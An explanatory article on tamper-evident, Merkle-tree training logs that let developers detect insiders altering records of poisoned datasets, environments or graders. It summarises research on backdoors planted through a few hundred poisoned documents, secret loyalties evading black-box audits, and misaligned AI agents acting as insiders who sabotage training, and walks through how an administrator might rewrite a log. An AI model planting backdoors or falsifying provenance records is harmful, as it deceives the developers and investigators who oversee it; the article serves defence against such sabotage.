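# Tamper-evident append-only logs for AI training records

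## Why training records need protection from insiders

A company that trains AI models keeps records of which datasets, code and settings it used, and who added what. These records matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose a trained model behaves in a way the company did not intend, and the likely cause is material that someone planted in its training. An investigator traces the model back to the run that produced it, then to the files used in that run, then to the people who supplied them. Each step depends on the records, which the person who planted the material may have permission to edit.

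A tamper-evident append-only log lets people add training records but not secretly rewrite existing ones. Someone can still alter a record, so the log isn't tamper-proof, but the change leaves a mismatch that somebody else can detect.

### Training runs, poison and records

A training run adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, in many small steps. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, most of it from the public web. Post-training then uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material to turn the model into a usable assistant or agent.

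Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The environment is the task together with the software around it, such as a folder of faulty code and the tools to repair it. The grader is the program, or sometimes another model, that scores each attempt. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi et al., 2026) describes a common method in which the model makes several attempts at one task, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two attempts out of eight score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the two that scored 1 become more likely, so whoever sets the scoring rules controls what the model learns.

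Poison is training material that someone has altered to make the model learn something its developer did not intend. It can be in a dataset, an environment or a grader. The aim is often to create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

A provenance record lists what went into a training run (data, environments, graders, code, settings) and who put it there. Such records rely on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that produces it too. An investigator who has a file's hash from March can therefore check in June whether the file has changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a person who can replace both the file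 and its recorded hash can make them match again.

A signer computes a digital signature from the data and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly these data. The check does not show whether the data are true, and it does not protect against the holder of the private key, who can sign a false replacement as easily as the original.

### How little poison is enough

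Training records need to be detailed enough to reveal small changes to the data, because a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when given a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

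For a record-keeper, the absolute number matters more than the percentage. That much plain text is a couple of megabytes, so it fits in one file, which may have only one provenance record. If that record is false or missing, the developer's list of inputs can be more than 99.999% complete and still not help the investigator.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, but it is easy to teach, and they did not test whether it survives realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a harder behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's command on the user's machine. They poisoned only the pretraining text and kept every later stage clean. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model, at 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test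 prompts for one type of trigger and on 10.5% for another. With 2,500 documents, a two-hundredth of that amount, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run with the weaker trigger. The 250-document figure therefore does not apply to backdoors in general, and a harmful behaviour that lasts may require many more. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

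Reinforcement learning also looks vulnerable to small numbers of poisoned samples. Guo and colleagues implanted a backdoor with about 200 of them, roughly 2% of the training set on average, without changing the grader. A developer who had recorded only the grader's hash would have found that it still matched and missed the poisoning.

### Three insiders

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, name four kinds of attacker who might tamper with training data: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They rate nation-states the most likely and insiders moderately likely, but the categories overlap, since an intelligence service can recruit an employee. An outsider can put poisoned data on the public web and hope that a developer collects it. But post-training material comes mostly from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires inside access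 (user feedback is one exception). Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this material less rigorously than web text.

An insider's motive matters less to the design of a log than what the insider can write to. For example, a hypothetical reinforcement learning run has a log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and entry 5 registers a poisoned environment. Three insiders could try to hide it.

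| Insider | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who can edit training material | Datasets, environments and graders, and any record in files or databases open to that employee | Existing log entries; anything that needs the log's signing key |
| An administrator who also controls the log and its keys | All of the above, plus the log: rewrite entry 5, recompute every hash that depends on it, sign the result | Copies of the log's earlier state that other people hold |
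| The developer acting as a whole | Everything inside the company, including backups, internal copies and the version that outsiders get to see | What outside parties already hold |

After the run, the employee can replace the poisoned environment with a clean one and edit the notes to match. If entry 5 holds the hash of the original files, the replacement files won't match it. But the administrator can alter the log to remove that mismatch, so a log controlled by one person gives no protection against that person. If the developer as a whole is the adversary, a second administrator on another team doesn't help either.

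That last adversary does not require the entire staff to conspire. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists an AI company's executive among the people a secretly loyal model might serve. A company might also have a more ordinary reason to alter its records, such as a lawsuit.

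An AI agent with write access is an insider too. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, treat rogue employees and misbehaving models as parallel threats that could each poison synthetic data or reinforcement learning environments, or corrupt the training code. They point out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already counts sabotage by models among the insider threats that its signatories must guard against. An agent's place in the table depends on its permissions. An agent that can commit changes to the environment repository belongs with the employee who can do the same, and one that runs with the log server's credentials is an administrator.

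Developers do not claim to have solved the problem of human insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's security standards.

### The ByteDance case

A public example of alleged insider sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August. According to the translation in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, ByteDance said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in the commercial technology team. The company added that it had informed the intern's university and that the interference had not affected its online business, commercial projects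 or large models.

Rumours described 8,000 affected graphics processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. The $10 million figure in that article's headline comes from social media posts, not the company.

Wu, writing for the news site TechNode, relayed an account from the Chinese outlet Jiemian that falls between ByteDance's statement and the rumours. Jiemian reported that in June a doctoral student, frustrated with how the team divided its resources, used a vulnerability connected with the Hugging Face platform to insert destructive code into shared models. According to the same account, training became unstable and another team at the company could not work out why. ByteDance's statement, as the press reported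 it, does not include these details.

ByteDance then sued, asking a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), a further 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The court agreed to hear the case. ByteDance declined to comment on the suit and the former intern did not immediately respond to questions, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). These reports date from the filing, so the claims in them are allegations.

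These accounts don't establish that anyone altered records. The accusation concerns code, and neither the company's reported statement nor the reported claims in the suit mention altered logs. The case is decent evidence that an insider can disrupt training and, if Jiemian's report was right, that competent engineers may then fail to find the cause. Any claim that a saboteur would also edit the records rests on reasoning about access and incentives rather than on this case.

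### The argument for tracking all training data

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, sorts developers' defences into three plans in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). Under Plan A, a developer stops anyone from swapping a widely used model for a different one, audits the trained model, and tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B drops only the tracking, and Plan C has only the audits. Davidson suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C, but he labels the work a rough research note and offers no survey of what companies do.

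Davidson argues for tracking every input because poisoned data then has to get past filters applied to all the data, and the developer can return to the saved data when auditing the finished model. Without the record, an attacker can add data that nobody inspects, and auditors must find an unknown trigger by testing only the model. Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end. He also argues for starting early, because if research shows that defenders win only when they have recorded everything, companies will need to begin building the infrastructure well before the danger arrives.

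Some of the case for waiting comes from Davidson himself. He thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. In January 2026 he also wrote that black-box audits, which test a model only by its responses, could probably catch a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) has since weakened that second point. It found that detection by such audits stayed low overall, while monitoring the training dataset reliably identified poisoned samples.

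But inspecting the data can fail too. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which an AI judge cannot pick out the poisoned samples even when told exactly how the poisoning works. This weakens the case for relying on filtering data before training, but it arguably strengthens the case for keeping the record, because a developer who still has the data can search it again once better tools exist.

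Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations are more practical than Davidson's. They recommend storage that resists modification, approval by more than one person for changes to a dataset, and periodic re-hashing to catch silent edits. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation applied to the data, so that investigators can find the step at which poisoning occurred, and recording the source of each item, including which model generated any synthetic data. They concede that many of their security measures slow developers down enough to deter adoption.

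### Three questions about any record

An investigator looking at entry 5 needs answers to three separate questions, and a log is not equally good at all of them.

A tamper-evident log lets people check directly whether a record was changed later. It combines the hashes of its entries in a Merkle tree, so a change to any entry changes the single hash at the top. Anyone who kept the earlier top hash can expose the change. If nobody outside the administrator's reach kept it, the administrator can still rewrite the log undetected.

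The log cannot show whether a record was true when its author wrote it. The culprit could have registered the hash of a clean environment as entry 5 and trained the model on the poisoned one. The log would then contain a false entry with a valid signature, and exposing it would require comparing the entry with the training that actually took place.

The log can reveal that someone removed an entry, but not that an entry was never written, because an omission leaves no gap in the numbering and no mismatched hash. If the poisoned environment reached the training cluster by a path that bypasses registration, the log could hold seven accurate entries and pass every cryptographic check. To detect the omission, the investigator would need an independent list of what the cluster loaded.

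## Deciding what to record and when

The hypothetical run with the poisoned environment, which serves as the example from here on, trains a model to repair faulty code. The model starts from existing weights, works on repair tasks in two environments and learns from the scores of one grader. The run's eight log entries are:

| Entry | Time (UTC) | What it registers | What its hashes cover |
|---|---|---|---|
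| 0 | 3 March, 09:00 | Starting model | The weights before the run |
| 1 | 3 March, 09:10 | Dataset | The descriptions of the repair tasks |
| 2 | 3 March, 09:25 | Grader | The scoring program and its tests |
| 3 | 3 March, 09:40 | Code and settings | Training code, software versions, configuration, random seeds |
| 4 | 3 March, 10:05 | Environment A | Every file in the environment |
| 5 | 3 March, 10:20 | Environment B (poisoned) | Every file in the environment |
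| 6 | 3 March, 11:00 | Approval | The list of entries 0 to 5 that this run may use |
| 7 | 4 March, 02:30 | Results | The model checkpoints, and a list of what each training step used |

The training job starts at 11:05, five minutes after the approval. Model checkpoints are copies of the weights that the job saves as it goes. (A log has checkpoints too, but those are signed statements of its size and top hash.)

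Entry 3 needs more than a link to the code repository. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an engineer needs to reproduce a model's output exactly, including the model's hash, the template text around each message, the versions of drivers and libraries, the number and layout of the processors, and the state of the random-number generator. If the grader is itself a model, entry 2 needs most of the same information. Even a complete list doesn't guarantee an identical result, because some operations can vary between runs, but it shows an investigator which known conditions differed.

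A hash covers only the files that went into it. If an environment downloads a software package every time it starts, someone can poison the package without changing the environment's hash. The environment's author should copy such packages into the environment before registering it.

Entry 6 records a decision and no new material. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that approvals and waivers should be separate log entries, with their reasons and scope, because companies tend to leave them in email threads. An approval also has a security use. A developer's log may contain environments that its own researchers poisoned for an experiment. Their hashes are in the log, so a check that only tests whether a file has been logged would let them into any run. With entry 6, the check can require that somebody approved the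 file for this run.

Entry 5 in full looks like this:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Version 1 | Fixes the order and length of the fields |
| Type | Environment | Separates it from datasets, graders and so on |
| Run | Run 412 | Ties the entry to one run |
| Name code | Keyed hash of the environment's name | Lets its author find every entry about it |
| Content hash | Salted hash of the manifest, a list of all files and their hashes | Commits to every file |
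| Source hash | Salted hash of the provenance record | Commits to who wrote the environment, from what sources and with which models |
| Replaces | None | Points to the earlier version, if there is one |
| Claimed time | 3 March, 10:20 | Gives the time on the author's clock |
| Signers | Key numbers of the author and a reviewer | Show which public keys to check |
| Signatures | One from each signer, over all the fields above | Show that both keys approved the same entry |

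Salted and keyed hashes stop outsiders from working out the content by guessing. An entry's timestamp is only a claim by whoever wrote the entry. Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, note that an attacker may set a local clock wrongly, whereas a ledger preserves the order of publication. The order of entries 5 and 6 is therefore better evidence of which was published first than their timestamps are, as long as nobody has rewritten the log.

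### Commit before use

The most important rule is that a file's hash must be in the log before the training job may load the file. The loader, the program that reads files into the job, has to enforce this by refusing any file whose hash isn't in the log. The employee who poisoned environment B must then either register the poisoned files, which leaves a lasting hash of them, or register clean files, in which case the loader will accept only the clean ones.

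*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) describes such a check for a model that identifies vehicles by their sound. Before loading any data, the training program recomputes a single hash for the whole dataset and aborts if it doesn't match the committed one. The check has to catch small changes. In the paper's attack, relabelling 48 of the training set's roughly 182 truck recordings as cars made the model mistake 95.7% of test trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. But Dahme computes the dataset hash only after processing the audio, so an insider who changes the labels earlier gets a valid hash for poisoned data. In Dahme's wider design, each earlier stage also signs its output, which would expose changes made between stages but not a false label from the person who signs.

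Suppose the log instead collected hashes once a day, at midnight. The job copies the poisoned environment to the cluster at 11:05. The employee then has almost 13 hours to put clean files back in the repository, and at midnight the log records the repository's clean hash, which doesn't match the environment used in training.

Shortening the delay to one minute would stop someone who has to swap the folder by hand, but not a prepared script, which can do it in seconds. The longer the delay, the more time there is for a crash, accidental or deliberate, to destroy the only evidence of what the job loaded. If the entry has to come before the run, any delay between them gives reviewers time to inspect the exact files the job will use, in this case from 10:20 to 11:05.

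If the loader hashes a file on a shared disk and then reads it again for training, an insider can still replace the file between the two reads. The loader should instead make a private copy, hash that copy and train on it. Large datasets often arrive as a stream, and Stokes and colleagues suggest verifying these continuously during training.

In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become training material, so nobody can log them before the run. The job can still record each group of attempts before training on them. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, describes a system that keeps an exact record by capturing tokens as they enter and leave the model, along with the model version and the episode they belong to. A chat transcript is not enough, because turning tokens into text and back can change them. If the text before a model's turn changes without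 explanation, the system keeps the episode for audit but excludes it from training. A developer worried about insiders would also commit these records to the log.

All of this relies on a loader that no one has tampered with. An administrator who can replace the loader can remove the check, though hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it is running, may reveal the replacement. Engineers will probably also want an emergency override for when the log is down. Each use should require a waiver, logged like any other approval.

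### When an entry counts as recorded

A loader that waits for an entry needs a signal that the entry exists. When a program writes to a file, the operating system often holds the data in memory before putting it on disk. The program carries on as if the write had finished, but a power cut before the data reaches the disk erases it.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that logs decisions about AI requests. It doesn't log training, but a training log raises the same question of when to acknowledge a record. For each record, the prototype returns a signed receipt with a "durable" field. In its fast mode the field is false, because the record may still be only in memory. In its two slower modes, the prototype forces the record onto storage before returning a receipt with the field set to true.

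Beshane measured request rates and delays on one Apple M4 Pro machine with four threads. The fast mode handled 27,193 requests per second, with a median delay of 141.9 microseconds. The slower modes handled about 242 per second, with a median delay of 16.0 milliseconds, roughly 113 times as long. More threads did not help, because the records have to go into a single order, so each thread waits its turn. With eight threads, the median delay rose to about 32 milliseconds.

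This delay is negligible for the example run, whose eight entries take about an eighth of a second in total at 16 milliseconds each. The loader should therefore accept only receipts marked durable. At 242 entries a second, though, a million separate entries would take more than an hour. A developer with that many records can write them to one file, force the file to storage once and log a single hash of it. The hashing is quick, and Beshane's prototype combined 100,000 records under one signed hash in 97 milliseconds.

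If the log server crashes just after writing entry 5, the author may never get the receipt and will submit the entry again. When Beshane's prototype receives an identical request, it returns the original result without adding a second record. It rejects a request that reuses an old identifier with different content. If a write fails, the prototype stops, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering, so a training log that works this way will sometimes hold up training.

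A durable receipt means only that the record should survive a crash, provided the disk and operating system behave as documented. Beshane explicitly excludes an attacker who replaces the code, keys and logs together, or who restores an older valid copy of the whole log. The administrator in the example can do both, so a durable receipt does not protect against them.

### How fine the records should be

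The option that takes the least storage is to record one hash for a whole dataset. If a single character changes, the hash no longer matches, but an investigator can't tell which of perhaps a billion documents is different. This is a serious limitation because 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

Hashing each batch (the group of samples that the model processes together) narrows the search. But Stokes and colleagues point out that engineers often choose the batch size by trial and error, so they would need a separate set of hashes for each size they might try. Dahme's design avoids this by hashing each sample with its identifier, label and file hashes, then combining the results into one hash for the dataset. A batch of any size is then a list of samples, and the log still needs only one entry.

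These hashes record what was available to the job, but not what it used or in what order. An investigator needs both to work out which model checkpoints were saved before the model trained on poisoned data. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded this information for every microbatch, the small group of examples that a processor handles at one time. Each record takes 32 bytes and includes the random seed, learning rate and step number. A separate file lists the identifiers of the examples in order. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the records and the list took up 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of the size of one model checkpoint. Across three models, this percentage ranged from 0.019% to 0.200%.

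That was enough detail to repeat the training on a single processor and get exactly the same weights. Abdullah X did not test training spread over many processors, which is how developers train large models. The paper also states that its hashes do not protect against an operator who controls both a file and its recorded hash, and suggests adding authenticated logging.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose a training ledger for a different purpose, pricing data by how much it improves a model. After each step, or at chosen points, the ledger records the identifiers of the documents used, the model's test results and a hash of its weights. Each entry also feeds into the hash of the next:

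h_t = SHA-256(h_{t−1} ‖ entry_t)

Here h_t is the hash after step t, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Changing entry 3 changes h_3 and every hash after it.

The ledger's dataset hash covers the documents' identifiers but not their text, so an insider can poison a document and keep its identifier without changing the hash, unless the identifier is derived from the text. Xu and colleagues say that the ledger doesn't verify that the training was done correctly. Their experiments test the pricing method on a model with 256 weights and a bias term, so they don't show how much computation it would take to hash billions of weights at every step.

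*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents the most detailed design, FG-Trac, which tracks individual samples. It records when each sample entered the pipeline, whether it went into the training or test set, and when the job used it. It also estimates how much each sample pushed the model towards particular predictions. The system periodically combines the records into a single hash, which it puts on a blockchain.

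On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images, FG-Trac raised the average time for one pass through the data from 9.31 to 9.47 seconds, which is less than the normal variation between passes. After 100 passes the records took up about 1.2 gigabytes, or roughly 200 bytes per image per pass. But for a model that diagnoses mental disorders from brain scans and patient data, a pass took 2.48 times as long on one dataset and 2.93 times on another. Part of the added time came from the influence estimates, which a provenance log doesn't need. These datasets had only 871 and 582 people, and a pass took about a second, so the ratios may not carry over to large models.

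Chen and colleagues showed that their records still matched the hashes on the blockchain, so nobody had changed them since they were committed. But FG-Trac collects records first and commits them later, and it states that it doesn't address operators who bypass or suppress logging before the commitment. Commit-before-use is meant to close that gap.

A compromise suits the example run. Each environment gets one log entry, which refers to a manifest containing a hash of every file. The job also keeps a list of what each step used, and entry 7 contains a hash of that list. Someone could still edit the list until 02:30 the next morning, so a more careful developer would log a hash of it every few minutes.

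### Why entries hold hashes and not contents

Training files are large and often confidential, and some contain personal data. An append-only log is a bad place for anything a developer may later have to delete. If entries hold only hashes, the developer can delete a file and leave the log intact, but nobody can then check what the file contained.

But a plain hash can reveal its content if the content is easy to guess. If a field held the hash of a reviewer's four-digit staff number, anyone who could read the log could hash all 10,000 possible numbers in well under a second and find the match. FG-Trac has this problem because it replaces each person's identifier with its plain SHA-256 hash. Someone with access to the records and a list of likely identifiers could learn who is in a medical dataset. An environment's files are much harder to guess, but if they come from a public code repository,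 a competitor could hash that repository and learn that the developer had trained on it.

The usual fix is a salt, a long random number that the author joins to the content before hashing:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

Here m is the content, r is a fresh 32-byte salt and c is the value that goes into the log. Without r, a guess at m can't be checked. The developer keeps r secret, stores it with the file and gives both to anyone entitled to check the entry. The salt doesn't help an insider substitute another file, because finding another salt and file that together produce the same c is as infeasible as it is for a plain hash.

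Salting gives the same file a different value each time, so nobody can search the log for it. A keyed hash solves this by using one secret key for every entry. The same name always gives the same value, and people without the key can't test guesses. But anyone with the key can test as many as they like, so the developer can't simply hand it to an outside auditor. Entry 5 therefore uses a keyed hash for the environment's name, which people need to look up, and salted hashes for everything else.

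### A worked case: Valsorda's keyserver

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda goes through these choices for a non-AI service, a keyserver where people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. A dishonest operator could hand out a false key and read the messages people encrypt with it. The log makes the operator commit publicly to every key it gives out, so the owner of an address can find a false one.

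In Valsorda's first version, each entry consisted of the email address and the key, so the log published every user's address. Hashing the addresses would not have fixed this, because an attacker could hash long lists of likely addresses and compare. Valsorda used a verifiable random function, a kind of keyed hash with a private and a public key. Only the server can compute the hash of an address, so outsiders can't test their guesses. The server can also produce a proof that the hash of a single address is correct, which anyone can check with the public key.

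The second change dealt with abuse. Nobody can remove an entry from the log, so a user could submit an offensive message disguised as a key and it would stay there permanently. Valsorda replaced the key with its hash and moved the key to an ordinary database. Each entry in the final design holds a 64-byte code for the address and a 32-byte hash of the key, 96 bytes in total. Before accepting a key, the user's software recomputes the key's hash, checks the proof for the address and confirms that the entry is in the log. The training loader follows the same rule.

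Once the log holds only hashes, the order of saving matters. The keyserver stores the original key before it logs the hash, since a lost key would look the same as a malicious key that the operator refuses to show. If the developer logged entry 5 and then lost the files in a crash, an investigator would have a hash with nothing to compare it to, and couldn't tell an accident from the destruction of evidence. The safe order for an environment is:

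1. The author saves the files, the manifest, the provenance record and the salts in write-once storage.
2. The reviewer inspects the saved copy, recomputes the hashes from it, and signs the entry along with the author.
3. The log adds the entry and returns a durable receipt.
4. After the run's approval, the loader accepts the files.

A failure after the first step leaves an unused file in storage, which does no harm.

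Valsorda also converts every address to lower case and trims spaces before using it. Otherwise, an owner who searched for "ana@example.com" would miss an entry for "Ana@example.com". Environment names need the same treatment, or an insider could register "Environment-B" as a separate item that the real author never sees.

The part of the design that relies on owners to check their own entries is harder to transfer. The owner of an email address knows which key is the right one. The author of an environment can spot a version that somebody else registered under the environment's name, but when the author is the culprit, someone else has to inspect the files.

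### Who signs an entry

The person who made the material signs its entry. In the design by Stokes and colleagues, the creator of each dataset, program or model signs its manifest, so one training run may involve many different keys. The signature shows whose key registered environment B, but it doesn't stop the key's owner from poisoning the environment.

Requiring a second signature makes the attack harder for one person. If the loader rejects any entry without valid signatures from two different people, the employee has to deceive a colleague, recruit one or steal a key. Each of these is riskier than acting alone, and the log records the number of the second key, which the investigator can follow up.

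A reviewer's signature confirms nothing about the files if the reviewer signs whatever hash the author sends. Computing the hash from the saved copy at least lets the reviewer know that the signed files are the inspected ones, though a well-hidden backdoor may still get past the inspection. An AI agent that reviews environments needs a key that the agents writing them can't use, or both signatures could come from the same compromised system.

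Requiring two signatures gives little protection against an administrator who also decides which keys are valid. The administrator could invent a reviewer, issue a key in that reviewer's name and supply both signatures. Adding a key to the approved list should therefore require two signatures and its own log entry, and the loader should reject any key added another way.

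## Building the Merkle tree and checking its proofs

Because signatures alone don't stop the administrator, the log needs a structure that exposes a rewrite to somebody outside the administrator's control.

### Hash chains

The simplest such structure is a hash chain like the one in Xu and colleagues' training ledger, where each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it. In the example run, changing entry 5 changes its hash, h_5, and the later hashes h_6 and h_7. If an employee edits the entry but not the hashes, anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

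But the administrator can recompute the chain too. Hashing needs no secret, so after editing entry 5, the administrator can calculate new values for h_5, h_6 and h_7 and overwrite the old ones. The new chain is valid and identical to one that contained the edited entry from the start. Even with a million entries, recomputing the chain takes a laptop a few seconds at most.

The edit is detectable only if someone outside the administrator's reach already holds the original h_5, h_6 or h_7. An old copy of h_4 doesn't help, because it covers only entries 0 to 4.

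*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) makes a stronger claim for a hash chain. The paper is about how an outside validator can follow changes in models that keep updating their own weights after deployment. Each hash in the chain covers the current weights, the previous hash and a hash of the latest batch of data. According to the paper, the validator "need only verify the chain tip" (the latest hash) to certify the whole history.

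Suppose a company rewrites step 50 of 100, recomputes the later hashes and gives the validator the new tip on the day of the audit. The validator will accept this tip because it matches the false history. Nagaraj's proof rules this out by assuming that the validator already holds the original tip. The proof is valid under that assumption, but it covers only the steps up to when the validator received the tip. Nagaraj's design reports hashes while the model runs, but only when the model's behaviour has shifted by more than a set amount, so the company could still rewrite anything that happened since the last report.

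The chain is also hard to check because each hash takes the full weights as input. To recompute the hash for step 50, the validator needs the weights from that step, and Nagaraj says that storing or transmitting the whole sequence of weights is infeasible. Putting a hash of the weights into the chain instead would avoid this.

Even a well-designed chain is slow to check. To verify that a chain of a million entries still extends h_5, an auditor who holds h_5 has to process every entry added since. A Merkle tree reduces this to about 20 hashes.

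### How the tree combines entries

A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962; Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives the usual definition, written for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its replacement, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162; Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), keeps the same tree but lets each log's operator choose the hash function from an approved list.

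The definition has one formula for entries and one for the nodes above them:

leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node hash = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. To build a tree of n entries, the log puts the first k on the left and the rest on the right, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. It then splits each side by the same rule until every entry stands alone. With eight entries, k is 4, and the example run gives this tree:

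```
                     R8
                /          \
           N03                N47
          /    \             /    \
       N01      N23       N45      N67
      /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
     L0  L1   L2  L3    L4  L5   L6  L7
```

L5 is the leaf hash of entry 5, N45 is the node over entries 4 and 5, and N03 is the node over entries 0 to 3. R8 is the root over all eight entries.

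At 10:20 on 3 March, just after entry 5 arrived, the log had six entries. The largest power of two below 6 is also 4, so the root was R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45). Both N03 and N45 reappear in the larger tree. Once a node has a full set of entries below it, its hash never changes, which is why the proofs can be short.

The prefixes prevent someone from passing off a node as an entry. Suppose the log left them out, and an employee submitted a 64-byte entry that looked like random data but consisted of two leaf hashes, one of them for an entry that registers a clean environment. The log would hash these 64 bytes exactly as it hashes a node with two children. The employee could later produce the clean environment's entry and a proof leading to the genuine root, although nobody had submitted that entry. With the prefixes, the log puts 0x00 before the 64 bytes and 0x01 before a node's children, so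 the hashes differ. A verifier that compares the proof's length with the size of the tree would also catch this trick, but the prefixes work even if a programmer forgets that check.

The operator publishes the log's size and root in a signed checkpoint, which Certificate Transparency calls a signed tree head. According to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to the Trillian log software, the operator cannot deny misbehaviour, because the signature commits it to that root.

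### Proving that an entry is in the log

An investigator has a copy of entry 5 and a checkpoint for eight entries, and wants to know whether the entry is in that tree. The log answers with an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes that the investigator needs to get from the entry to the root. For entry 5 these are L4, N67 and N03. The investigator computes:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
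|---|---|---|
| 1 | H(0x00 ‖ entry 5) | L5 |
| 2 | H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5) | N45 |
| 3 | H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67) | N47 |
| 4 | H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47) | R8 |

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log at position 5. The investigator didn't need to see any of the other entries.

The two hashes in each step must be in the right order, which depends on the entry's number in binary. Reading the digits from right to left, a 1 puts the supplied hash on the left and a 0 puts it on the right. Entry 5 is 101 in binary, so L4 goes on the left, N67 on the right and N03 on the left. Trees whose size isn't a power of two need an extra rule, and Laurie and colleagues give the full procedure.

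An inclusion proof applies to one checkpoint. When the loader checked entry 5 at 11:05 on 3 March, the log had seven entries, and the proof consisted of L4, L6 and N03.

### Proving that the log has only grown

Inclusion proofs don't show whether today's log still contains yesterday's entries. Suppose an auditor saved the checkpoint for six entries on 3 March and receives the checkpoint for eight entries the next morning. The auditor wants to confirm, without downloading the entries, that the first six are the same in both versions of the log.

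The log supplies a consistency proof, here N45, N67 and N03. The auditor uses these hashes to compute both roots:

| Step | Calculation | Result | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45) | R6 | Root in the saved checkpoint |
| 2 | H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67) | N47 | Nothing yet |
| 3 | H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47) | R8 | Root in the new checkpoint |

Both roots are computed from the same N03 and N45, which together cover entries 0 to 5. If both comparisons succeed, both trees contain the same six entries in the same order. N67 covers only entries that were added later.

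Some proofs are shorter. An auditor who had saved the checkpoint for four entries would already hold N03, the root of that tree, so the log would only need to send N47.

### What breaks when someone alters entry 5

Suppose the administrator now replaces entry 5 with a correctly signed entry for a clean environment. This changes the leaf hash to L5′, which changes the nodes above it to N45′ and N47′ and the root to R8′. The other hashes stay the same.

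If the administrator changes only the stored entry, the inclusion check fails. The investigator's calculation ends at R8′, but the checkpoint says R8.

A careful administrator also recomputes the tree and signs a new checkpoint containing the altered root, R8′. The inclusion check against the new checkpoint then passes, because hashing the altered entry with L4, N67 and N03 in turn produces R8′. An investigator who has only the new checkpoint sees nothing wrong.

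The auditor who saved the checkpoint for six entries does see it, because the consistency check fails whichever hash the administrator sends for entries 4 and 5:

| Hash sent | Root for six entries | Root for eight entries |
|---|---|---|
| Original N45 | R6, matches the saved checkpoint | R8, does not match the new checkpoint (R8′) |
| Altered N45′ | R6′, does not match the saved checkpoint (R6) | R8′, matches the new checkpoint |

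To pass both comparisons, the administrator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

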